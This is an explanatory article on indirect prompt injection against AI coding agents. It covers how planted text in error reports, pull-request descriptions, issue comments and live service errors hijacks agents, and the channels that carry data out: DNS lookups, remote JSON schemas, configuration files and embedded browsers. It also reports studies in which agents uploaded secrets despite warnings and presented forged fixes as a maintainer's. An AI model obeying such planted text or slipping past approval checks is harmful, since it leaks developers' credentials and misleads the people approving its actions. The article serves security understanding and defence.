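# Prompt injection in AI coding agents: data exfiltration, DNS channels and agents that rewrite their own configuration

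## Coding agents, their permissions and indirect prompt injection

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and fetch data until it has finished a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, including open-source code, bug reports, web pages and the output of other people's tools. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that the attack could make coding agents hand over secrets, run an attacker's commands on a developer's computer, and turn off the prompts that ask the developer to approve the agent's actions.

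### One request through the agent loop

When a developer starts an agent in the folder of an unfamiliar project they have downloaded and types "explain this file", the program sends the model much more than those three words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex sends, which includes general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, standing instructions from several sources, the current folder, and finally the developer's message. All this text is the model's context. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight it should have.

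The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call. To explain a file, it first has to see the contents, so it requests a read. That request is only text. The surrounding program decides whether to carry it out and, if it does, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The model may then request a second file that the first one imports, or the project's recent history, and the cycle repeats until it writes a reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. In Codex, the old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one, so the first file's contents are still there at the fortieth call, unless the program has condensed the conversation because it grew too long.

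Now suppose the file also contains instructions for any agent that reads it. The developer's request and the program haven't changed, but the instructions enter the model's context with the rest of the file, and its next tool call may follow them. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the lack of a structural boundary between the developer's prompts, the project's files and live external data, which all reach the model as a single stream of tokens.

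### What the program checks, and what it leaves to a model

An agent's file tools read, search and edit files. Its shell tool, which gives it by far its broadest power, runs commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could. MCP servers are separate programs that offer an agent extra tools or data, such as weather forecasts or database access, through the Model Context Protocol. The agent's own defences only partly cover them. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server.

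Several controls stand between a requested tool call and the action, and they differ in what decides the outcome.

| Control | What it does | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the files and networks that a command can reach | The operating system or a virtual machine |
| Allowlist and deny rules | Match a tool call against stored patterns, then let it run or refuse it | Ordinary code in the agent's program |
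| Hook | Runs a command at a set moment; before a tool call, it can refuse the call | Usually ordinary code that the user or the project supplies |
| Approval prompt | Holds the tool call and puts a question to the user | Code raises the question, a person answers it |
| Automatic reviewer | Judges the tool call in the user's place | A second model |
| Standing instructions | Tell the agent how to behave in this project | The model that is doing the work |

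According to Anthropic, when a program built on Claude Code's development kit receives a tool call, it runs hooks first, then checks deny rules, then applies the session's permission mode. A deny rule overrides any allow rule, however specific. Anthropic states explicitly that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. A line in CLAUDE.md, the file where a project keeps its instructions for Claude Code, affects what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

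A coding agent asked to "explain this file" can usually do so without asking the user for approval. Claude Code can read files in the working folder unprompted and has a built-in list of read-only shell commands that ordinarily run without asking. VS Code also approves common read-only commands by default. This is sensible protection against accidents, since reading a file breaks nothing, but reading is also how hostile text gets in during an injection attack. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes one design that treats reading as a risk. In VS Code's older "Local" sessions, the user approves contact with a web address and then separately approves adding the fetched content to the context. Microsoft will remove that session type in February 2027.

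Command rules match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that blocks a program in its usual form will miss the same program in another form, which is why Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls its automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". One of its gaps is that VS Code parses commands for two other shells with the grammar of bash. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks for permission before its file tools go outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that a shell command, once the developer approves it, can write anywhere the developer's account can.

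A model now often makes the decision about a risky command, which used to fall to a person. An auto-approve mode lets the agent act without approval prompts. By late 2026, a milder version called auto mode was Claude Code's default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, while reads and most edits inside the working folder skip review. VS Code has an equivalent that users can select, and Codex has an optional reviewer agent.

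To protect the classifier from prompt injection, Claude Code strips tool results from the requests it sends to it, so instructions in a hostile file cannot reach it directly. However, the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, and a downloaded project can include its own copy. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A more permissive mode, bypassPermissions, has no reviewer, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments because it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions".

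A sandbox limits what a command can do even if nobody understands the command. The operating system refuses access to anything outside the limits, whether the request came from the developer or from text written by a stranger. Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy decides when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine starts with no network access for commands and with write access to little beyond the workspace, the project folder in which the agent works. Claude Code users have to turn their sandbox on, and Microsoft still labels VS Code's sandbox a preview. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that its sandbox applies to supported processes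 and not to every tool, and that credentials and developer-tool folders can extend access beyond the workspace.

Most of these settings are stored in configuration files, some of which are part of the project. A repository can therefore supply allow rules, hooks and a list of MCP servers to anyone who opens it. Claude Code does not apply a project's allow rules until the developer accepts a workspace trust dialog, but it applies deny rules at once because they can only restrict. Unattended runs never show the dialog, and Anthropic tells developers to decide in advance what an unfamiliar repository may run on their machine. An agent that can edit files could also edit its own configuration files. Codex keeps its configuration folder inside the project read-only by default, and Claude Code puts writes to such files through a separate check that the allow rules in its settings cannot waive.

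### What counts as indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent reads while working, so that the model will act on them. The attack succeeds when the model follows those instructions instead of the user's request, either in the tool calls it requests or in its reply.

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves documents for its model, anyone who can get text into those documents can give the model instructions remotely. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. For code completion, they proposed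 that an attacker could put the instructions in public repositories, in code that developers import. Completion engines at the time could only suggest a few lines, which the developer accepted or ignored. But Greshake and colleagues also compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and warned that the danger would grow as systems acted with less oversight. The comparison is now nearly literal for a model with a shell tool, because injected text can lead it to run commands.

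In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's maker. That can matter for a public chatbot with a confidential set-up. It matters much less for a coding agent on the user's own machine, because a developer who talks the agent into running a command could have run it anyway. Greshake and colleagues describe a borderline delivery method in which the attacker hides instructions in a snippet on a website, and the user copies the snippet and pastes it into the chat. This is still indirect injection, because the definition depends on who wrote the instructions.

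Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection, but it is a different problem. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, for instance by inventing a scenario in which the model has no restrictions. An injected instruction may call only for actions that developers request every day, such as reading a settings file, installing a package or contacting a server. The action is harmful because the request comes from an attacker. A model could therefore be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still follow injected instructions.

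Instructions planted in a repository are prose that takes effect only when a model reads it, whereas ordinary malware is a program that somebody has to run. A compiler skips over such instructions in a comment. Unlike fixed code, an injected attack also adapts as the agent carries it out. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an injection told the agent to find cloud credentials. The agent began scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder for efficiency, a step that nobody had written into the injection.

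Real attacks mix the two, and some flaws in coding agents involve no injection. Liu and colleagues describe a Claude Code vulnerability, listed as CVE-2025-65099 in the public catalogue of software flaws, in which a project's configuration file caused code to run before the trust dialog appeared. By their account, the flaw was in how the program started up, so even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented the attack.

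Finally, agents do damage without an attacker. They misread a request, delete the wrong folder, or push code to a place the user never mentioned. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases in describing the classifier, which should block actions that go beyond the user's request and actions that seem to stem from hostile content. The damage may look the same, but only an attacker can study a failed attempt and try again with better wording. Sandboxes help with both attacks and mistakes, whereas a filter for hostile text does not prevent mistakes.

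### Why a coding agent has more to lose than a chatbot

A successful injection against a plain chatbot produces bad text, which the user can still reject. A coding agent takes actions, and on a developer's own machine it normally does so with the developer's privileges. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* lists what an agent without isolation puts at risk on a workstation: passwords, source code, personal files, and credentials that open other systems. Those credentials make developers attractive targets, since a single key can give an attacker access to a company's servers. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that restoring the project's files does not reverse commands and network requests that have already finished.

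Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that filters on input and output can cover a model that takes one input and gives one answer, but an agent can cause harm through a combination of individually permitted actions. For example, an agent's job may require it to open a file of credentials and contact a web server, and together these actions could leak the credentials.

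Liu and colleagues tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 injections covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. They placed the injections in coding rule files, which tell an agent how to write code for a project, then gave the agents normal tasks in five real codebases and recorded which commands ran. The attack success rate, the share of injections that made the agent do what the attacker wanted, ranged from 41% to 84%. These rates are out of date, because the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have long been superseded. Using rule files also made the attacks easier, because an agent loads these files in order to follow them. The agents' actions are probably less dated than the success rates. The agents searched for cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that let a developer log in to other machines),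 created user accounts, and installed scheduled jobs that would preserve the attacker's access.

Unless a case involves more, the attacker controls only some text that the agent will read. They have no account on the machine, no program running there and no view of the screen. They do not choose the user's request, the model or the permission settings, and may have to guess at all of them. Every step of the attack has to happen through tool calls that the agent can make and that the remaining checks allow. Because the attacker cannot see the machine, they cannot use a secret the agent has found until some action sends it off the machine.

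## How outside text comes to direct a coding agent

An attacker with no access to a developer's machine has to put instructions somewhere the agent will later read them. Anyone on the internet can write to some of these places, while others are open only to people the project already trusts to some degree.

| Material | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Error reports | Anyone who has the application's reporting key, which is often public | When a developer asks it to fix reported errors |
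| Web pages | The page's owner, and anyone who can post on the page | When it looks something up |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When it fixes a bug or reviews a change |
| README files and code comments | The project's maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and the authors of imported packages | When it works on the code |
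| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | Before it chooses a tool |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | After a tool call |

It is relatively hard for an attacker to change the files in an established project, because a maintainer has to accept the change first. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository doesn't have that protection, since the stranger wrote every file in it. The coding rule files that Liu and colleagues used in their tests can also arrive in a downloaded repository.

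An attacker can post text in an issue (a bug report or request in a project's tracker) or a pull request (a proposed change to its code), and the agent will read it as part of its normal work, without anyone having to accept it first. Microsoft (2026) found that untrusted text in issue bodies, pull request descriptions and comments could lead Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a project's automated workflows, to expose the workflow's secrets. According to HEAL Security, Microsoft's test injection was worded as a request for a compliance review, which looked harmless to a human reviewer and did not trigger the model's safety filters. Anthropic released a fix in May 2026.

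Tools add both descriptions and results to the text a model reads. A tool's description states what the tool does and when to use it, and few users read it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* points out that a tool's name and user-facing summary may look unchanged after someone has altered the metadata that guides the agent. Tool results are a larger problem because a tool that works as intended can still return text written by an attacker. For example, a server that fetches issues returns whatever people wrote in them.

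An attacker can also hide planted text from people in several of these places. Web pages and formatted descriptions can contain comments or passages that a browser does not display, but an agent's tool may pass the underlying source to the model. Some tools prevent this by removing invisible content first, but that doesn't help with visible text that nobody reads, such as the body of one error report among hundreds.

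### Agentjacking: a public key and a fake error report

In June 2026, Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, described an attack through Sentry, a widely used service that collects error reports from running applications. Each application sends its reports with a key called a DSN. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to include in a website's public code because it lets its holder submit reports but not read them.

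Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that an attacker needed only a Sentry key, because Sentry accepted arbitrary content from anyone who had it and Sentry's MCP server returned that content to coding agents as trusted output. Tenet submitted an error containing a false "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the project's unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the recommended command with the developer's privileges.

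Sentry's assumption about the key was reasonable when only people read the reports. A false report might waste an engineer's time, but it could not run anything. False reports became dangerous when developers connected the reports to a coding agent that could run shell commands.

The developer saw little unusual, because they had asked for a bug fix and the agent appeared to be following the monitoring service's guidance. In the test, the command installed a harmless package that Tenet controlled. Tenet says a malicious one could have reached cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Security products on the machine and the network missed the attack because the agent had permission for every step.

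*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Forkast attributes the same figure to Claude Code alone, so it is an unreliable basis for comparing products. Tenet says the attack needed no user interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow, but for many developers that workflow includes clicking through approval prompts, so it is unclear how often a developer had a chance to stop the command.

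Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. These organisations could receive a fake report, but they had not necessarily connected an agent to Sentry. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations, including a Fortune 100 technology company, ran the test package, which is better evidence of real exposure.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. An attacker could get around such a filter by rewording the text. Sentry's position is understandable, though, because an error-tracking service has to accept text from applications it doesn't control and can't identify which sentences a model will later treat as instructions.

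In a follow-up by Tenet, the attack reached the coding agent through another AI system. According to SecurityWeek, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a crafted report and presented the false fix as its own suggestion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Checking which service had sent the advice would not have exposed the attack, because the advice did come from Sentry's system.

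### Azure DevOps: a comment the reviewer could not see

On July 21, 2026, the security company Manifold Security published an attack that used a hidden comment in the description of a pull request on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. The attacker had to be able to write a pull request description in one project. In a company's private project, the attacker could be a contractor or someone using a colleague's stolen account.

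Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that the injection could make an agent fetch sensitive data using the permissions of the developer reviewing the change. If the reviewer could open five projects and the attacker only one, the agent could read from all five on the attacker's behalf. In Manifold's demonstration, data leaked from projects the attacker should not have been able to access.

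*Invisible Ink* (2026), an account by the security vendor Secure.com, reports that the tidy description of a small code change contained a block of hidden text. The agent could read the text, but the browser did not display it, so the reviewer would not have found it even by reading the page carefully.

Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps already used a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. But the server applied it inconsistently, and Aviatrix traces the flaw to pull request descriptions, which the server did not mark. Marking descriptions too would be an obvious repair, but it would still depend on the model giving the marks more weight than the text inside them.

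### Why the model follows planted text

The program tags each item in the context with its role, and developers train models to follow text tagged as the user's and to treat text tagged as a tool result only as information. But the tags are part of the same stream as the text they enclose, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

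A model might ignore a planted command because it detects that the command came from a web page. If so, the attacker's wording shouldn't matter. Or it might detect a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, and an unfamiliar approach could still work. Ye and colleagues designed an attack to find out which was happening.

In one experiment, an agent with a shell and a workspace containing a file of secrets was asked to summarise a web page. The experiment used two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version hid a fake user command to find the secrets file and send it to an outside server. The other hid the same kind of command plus a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed.

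The false command alone succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time for every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, for which it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript that Ye and colleagues published, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed but then uploaded them anyway.

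Another model judged the transcripts and counted any attempt to send the file, whether or not the upload finished, so the percentages measure attempts rather than successful thefts. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot this particular forgery. The contrast between the two versions matters more than either rate, because models that almost never obeyed a plain false command usually obeyed it when the text beside it resembled their own reasoning.

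A related experiment by Ye and colleagues is strong evidence that the extra paragraph worked mainly because of its style, rather than because its argument was persuasive. They used forged reasoning to get chat models to answer harmful requests. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%. When they rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the phrasing typical of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

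Ye and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. They placed identical neutral passages inside each kind of role tag and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only what the tags changed. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a tool result. Across four open-weight models, the probes still gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's, and a probability of 20% or less of coming from a tool.

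Ye and colleagues also linked these readings to behaviour by keeping one planted request fixed and varying the words around it, for example by stating that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest probe ratings for user text and 70% in the group with the highest. The framing might also have influenced the model in some other way, so this is weaker evidence of the cause than the rewriting experiment. But the probe readings still predicted success among attempts that claimed the same speaker. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it remains unknown whether the largest models represent roles in the same way.

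Role confusion would explain why a warning had so little effect in Tenet's tests. An instruction to ignore untrusted data helps only if the model classes the planted text as untrusted, and a fake resolution written in Sentry's format looks as if it came from Sentry. Role confusion would also explain why low scores on known attacks can mislead, because a model may have learned to recognize common injections without learning to track where text comes from.

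### False facts instead of orders

Some planted text does not try to sound like the user. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an error by applying the solution that a maintainer posted in a public issue. The request is careful because it rules out advice from strangers. The agent fetches the comments, each with its author's name and role. GitHub supplies those details, so the commenter cannot change them.

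The commenter controls the body of the comment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can write a body that resembles the end of one comment record and the start of another, with a maintainer named as the author of the second. Although the tool returns a single comment by a stranger, the model treats it as two and applies the fix attributed to the maintainer, which is the attacker's command.

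Choi and colleagues divide an agent's context into instructions and data, and divide the data into a trusted part, such as author names that the service supplies, and an untrusted part, such as the text of comments. The attacker can add material only to the untrusted part. In ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves almost as though this material were part of the instructions, whereas in agent data injection it behaves almost as though the material were trusted data. In the second case, the agent still does what the user asked, but it relies on false information.

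Older attacks on databases and websites also insert the punctuation that separates one field from the next. They work only if the punctuation is exactly right, because a conventional parser either recognises it or does not. Language models are less strict, and Choi and colleagues found that they accepted imitation separators that a parser would have treated as plain text. As a result, the usual defence of escaping special characters, which marks them as ordinary text, did not reliably stop the attack.

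They demonstrated the false-author attack on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attacker had to be able to comment on the issue and know roughly how the agent's tools format their results, which anyone can learn by running the same tools. All three agents asked for approval before running the command, but the explanation on the developer's screen wrongly presented it as the maintainer's fix. To catch the error, the developer would have had to open the issue and check who wrote the comment.

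A second attack on the same three agents falsified the record of what the agent had already done. The developer asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code was safe. The attacker's description of the change contained a fake tool call and a fake result that showed harmless code. The model treated the fake result as its own inspection of the code and proposed merging the real, malicious code. The approval prompt appeared again, and the reasoning beside it again made the action look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

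Choi and colleagues tested existing defences using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and similar settings, with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, ordinary instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and data injection in 49.1%. An input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. These were not coding tasks, so the percentages don't transfer directly to Claude Code or Codex. The filter's failure to flag any data injections is still informative, because it looks for instructions to the model, and a false author's name doesn't contain any.

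In the coding case, the forged comment contains a command, but a genuine maintainer's comment would too, and the user asked for it. A filter that blocked every suggested command would also block the fix.

Checking the agent's actions against the user's request worked little better. A reviewing model let 94 of the 108 data injections through. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them. The proposed actions matched the request, and only the facts behind them were wrong. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would be no better able to check who wrote a comment, because it does not receive tool results.

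Only a strict version of CaMeL stopped every data injection. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent may use it. With this defence, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without a defence. Another approach adds an unpredictable code to the names of data fields so that an attacker cannot forge a matching field. The agent then completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks still got through, mostly those that added a false entry to a list the agent processed as a whole.

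### Text planted in advance and text from a live source

In most of these cases, the attacker plants text in advance and waits for an agent to read it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an attacker who controls a running part of the software under development, such as another team's backend service. When the victim's agent calls the service, it returns an error message containing the injection. Fu and colleagues call this "direct" because the live service sends the text straight to the agent, but it is still indirect prompt injection in the usual sense because the attacker is not the user.

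Tenet's attacker needed only a public key to submit a false error report, but this attacker must run or have broken into a service that the victim's work depends on. However, this attacker no longer has to hope that the agent finds the right file or issue, because an agent repairing a failed connection has to read the error that the connection returns.

Fu and colleagues tested how much placement matters by putting byte-identical text in a static debugging file, in a log relevant to the task, or in an error message triggered by the agent's own action. The attacker wanted the agent to collect account information, leak an access key or change a file's permissions.

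| Where the identical text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

This text almost always succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was returned as the result of something the agent had just tried, but rarely when it was in a file. Tests that used only hostile files would therefore have made the model look nearly immune. The experiment does not fully separate timing from relevance, since an error returned by a failing service is also the most natural place to look for an explanation of the failure. The distinction rarely matters to an attacker, because the two usually occur together.

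These figures come from a simple research agent that ran without human approval. The method was also tested on commercial products with a wider set of ten attacks, and it succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both often resisted messages that named sensitive commands or files. Replacing those names with more general diagnostic language restored much of the attackers' success, which is consistent with the agents recognising dangerous phrases more than checking the source of the advice.

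Fu and colleagues contrast their attack with GitInject, an earlier study of injections through pull requests and configuration files in automated repository workflows. In their comparison, GitInject's text is in place before the agent starts. It can cross from an outsider's contribution into a project's own workflow, and a hijacked agent can copy it into new material that other agents will read, but it cannot respond to what the agent does. A live service can repeat its message when the agent retries, or wait for a particular request and then choose its next message based on what the agent has done.

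Fu and colleagues used this to trap agents in a loop. The service kept reporting that a repair was incomplete and telling the agent to rebuild and try again, up to a number of attempts the attacker had set. The agents used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as they did on the same task without the attack. The attack stole no data. The victim would have seen what looked like an agent working on a difficult bug, and would later have received a large bill.

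Tenet's fake error reports fall somewhere between the two. The attacker plants the report in advance and cannot see what the agent does with it, but the agent receives it as diagnostic information about the problem it is trying to solve. That may be part of why the attack worked so well with so little access. It also makes avoiding untrusted text impractical, because a developer can tell an agent not to read strangers' web pages, but the agent needs to read error messages to fix errors.

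## Data exfiltration: joining a secret to an outbound channel

Data exfiltration through a coding agent needs untrusted text, access to a secret, and an outbound channel that carries the secret to a place the attacker can see.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), gave this combination its usual name. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a means of external communication that could carry data out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft.

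People can assemble the combination by accident. A developer might install one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that reads private documents and another that fetches web pages. Neither provides the full combination alone, but once the same agent uses both, text on a web page can lead it to read the documents and send their contents out with its next request. Willison's main worry about MCP is that it encourages people to mix tools in this way, which no single vendor can prevent.

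Many coding agents can read untrusted text, access secrets and send data out without any extra tools. In Tenet's attack through Sentry, the untrusted text was the false error report, the secrets were the keys on the developer's machine, and the outbound channel was the network access of the package that the agent installed.

### Whether removing one link is enough

In principle, removing any one of untrusted text, secrets or the outbound channel is enough to prevent data theft. Without untrusted text, the attacker has no way to instruct the agent. Without secrets, the agent has nothing worth sending, and without an outbound channel, whatever it reads stays on the machine. But an injected agent with no network access could still do other damage, such as deleting the project's files or adding a flaw to code that the developer later publishes.

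In practice, it is hard to remove a link completely. Coding agents can't do much without untrusted text, and filtering that text only weakens the link. Willison is sceptical of filters, often sold as guardrails, that are advertised as catching 95% of attacks, and he calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

Removing access to secrets is more promising. A developer can run the agent in a virtual machine that contains the project and no credentials. But developers don't always know where their credentials are. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Claude Code had saved them in its settings files as part of commands that developers approved. The developers published these files themselves, but an injected agent could read the same files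 before they were published. Removing access also doesn't work when a company's source code is itself the secret, because the agent needs the code to do its job.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel that the attack used. This stopped the demonstrated attacks, but the models were still as easy to mislead as before, so anyone who found another channel could steal data again.

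### Channels that do not look like sending

Outbound channels are hard to list completely because a request for information also sends information. When a program requests a web page, it sends the page's full address to the server, and the server's owner can read that address in a log even if the page does not exist. An access key is short enough to fit in an address, so an agent can leak a key by trying to open a page whose address contains it.

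Willison's examples of outbound channels include a request to an online service, an image that loads from the web, and a link that the agent offers the user. With the link, the user sends the data by clicking, so the agent doesn't have to contact anyone. Even commands that only look something up can leak data. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, ran some commands without confirmation because it classed them as read-only. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* shows that a few of these could send data out through DNS.

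Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Instructions in one-pixel-high type in an online integration guide led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace, then have a subagent that operates a web browser visit a malicious site. Antigravity's makers had given the subagent web access so that it could read pages, but that access also let it send data out.

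### The remote JSON schema leak

The agent in the Antigravity case used a browser, but security researcher Ari Marzouk found a leak in which the agent uses no network tool. The Hacker News reported it in December 2025 as part of a wider survey of AI code editors.

The leak depends on an old feature of code editors. JSON is a common text format for settings and data. A JSON file can name a schema, a second file that describes the fields the first should contain. The editor uses the schema to check the JSON file for mistakes, downloading it if it is on the web.

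In Marzouk's attack, the injected agent reads a sensitive file and then writes a JSON file that refers to a schema on the attacker's domain. The editor requests the schema, and the request carries the stolen data to the attacker's server. The agent only reads one file and writes another, which coding agents do constantly. Many of the editors approve writes inside the workspace by default, so the developer may never see a prompt. Marzouk also found that the editor could make the request while it was still showing the change for review, so a developer who rejected the edit might already have lost the data.

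A control that covers only the agent's own web requests does not help here, because the editor makes the request. Fetching a schema was reasonable when a person had written the file and chosen the address. Marzouk says makers of AI editors treat such features "as inherently safe because they've been there for years".

The Hacker News lists six affected products and how their makers or the CVE catalogue dealt with the leak.

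| Product | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 |
| GitHub Copilot | No CVE |
| Kiro | No CVE |
| Claude Code | Anthropic addressed it with a security warning |

A CVE entry records a flaw but doesn't prove that it was fixed, so the list alone doesn't show which of the first five products have a fix. Anthropic's warning leaves prevention to the developer, who has to know that a change to a data file can trigger a download.

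In some products, the attack used a flawed search tool to reach the sensitive file, while in others the ordinary file-reading tool was enough. Fixing the search tool would protect only the files that no other tool could reach. Blocking automatic downloads from unfamiliar addresses would protect more, because it would close this channel for every secret, including any in the workspace that the agent has good reason to read.

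### Kiro: a folder name and a settings file

Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, had another leak in which the agent wrote data to a file and the editor sent it out. The security company Mindgard found the flaw and reported it to Amazon on December 11, 2025, according to its *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. The details received wide coverage in August 2026.

A repository containing a folder named with an attacker's instructions could make Kiro visit the attacker's website and submit the contents of local files, according to the vulnerability database AVID (2026), which credits the finding to Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard. A developer who checked every file in the project for hostile text could have missed the instructions in the folder's name.

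The data left through Kiro Powers, a feature that bundles MCP server settings with steering files, which are standing instructions for the agent. ClawBeat's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes how the agent read sensitive local information, wrote it into the editor's configuration, and then used an editor feature to start network activity. Mindgard's title identifies that activity as fetching the Powers registry. The attack used the configuration file to carry data out and did not require the agent to loosen its own permissions.

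The victim had to open the malicious project through its workspace file and then send the agent a message. Any message would do (breached.company, 2026), so a developer could have triggered the theft by asking what the project was for. These conditions are easy to meet, because opening a project and asking about it is the normal way to start using a code editor with an agent.

Mindgard confirmed the flaw in Kiro 0.7.45 on Windows. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.140, according to ClawBeat, whose summary is AI-generated. The flaw has no CVE identifier, so a company that relies on the CVE catalogue to decide which programs to update would not have found it there. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Steering File* describes a separate leak through Kiro's steering files, which Mindgard reported on December 8, three days before it reported this flaw. The two reports suggest that closing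 one route would not have made Kiro safe for opening hostile projects.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On October 29, 2026, the security company Forever Security published flaws in the embedded browsers of five tools, under the name EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains them as failures of three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write the address bar. Vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make them more useful to an agent, and one of these rules failed in each tool.

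| Tool | What the flaw allowed | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get a command to run after one keypress | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | The browser could show a false address | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop | A local file could read the rest of the disk | Not among the flaws still open |
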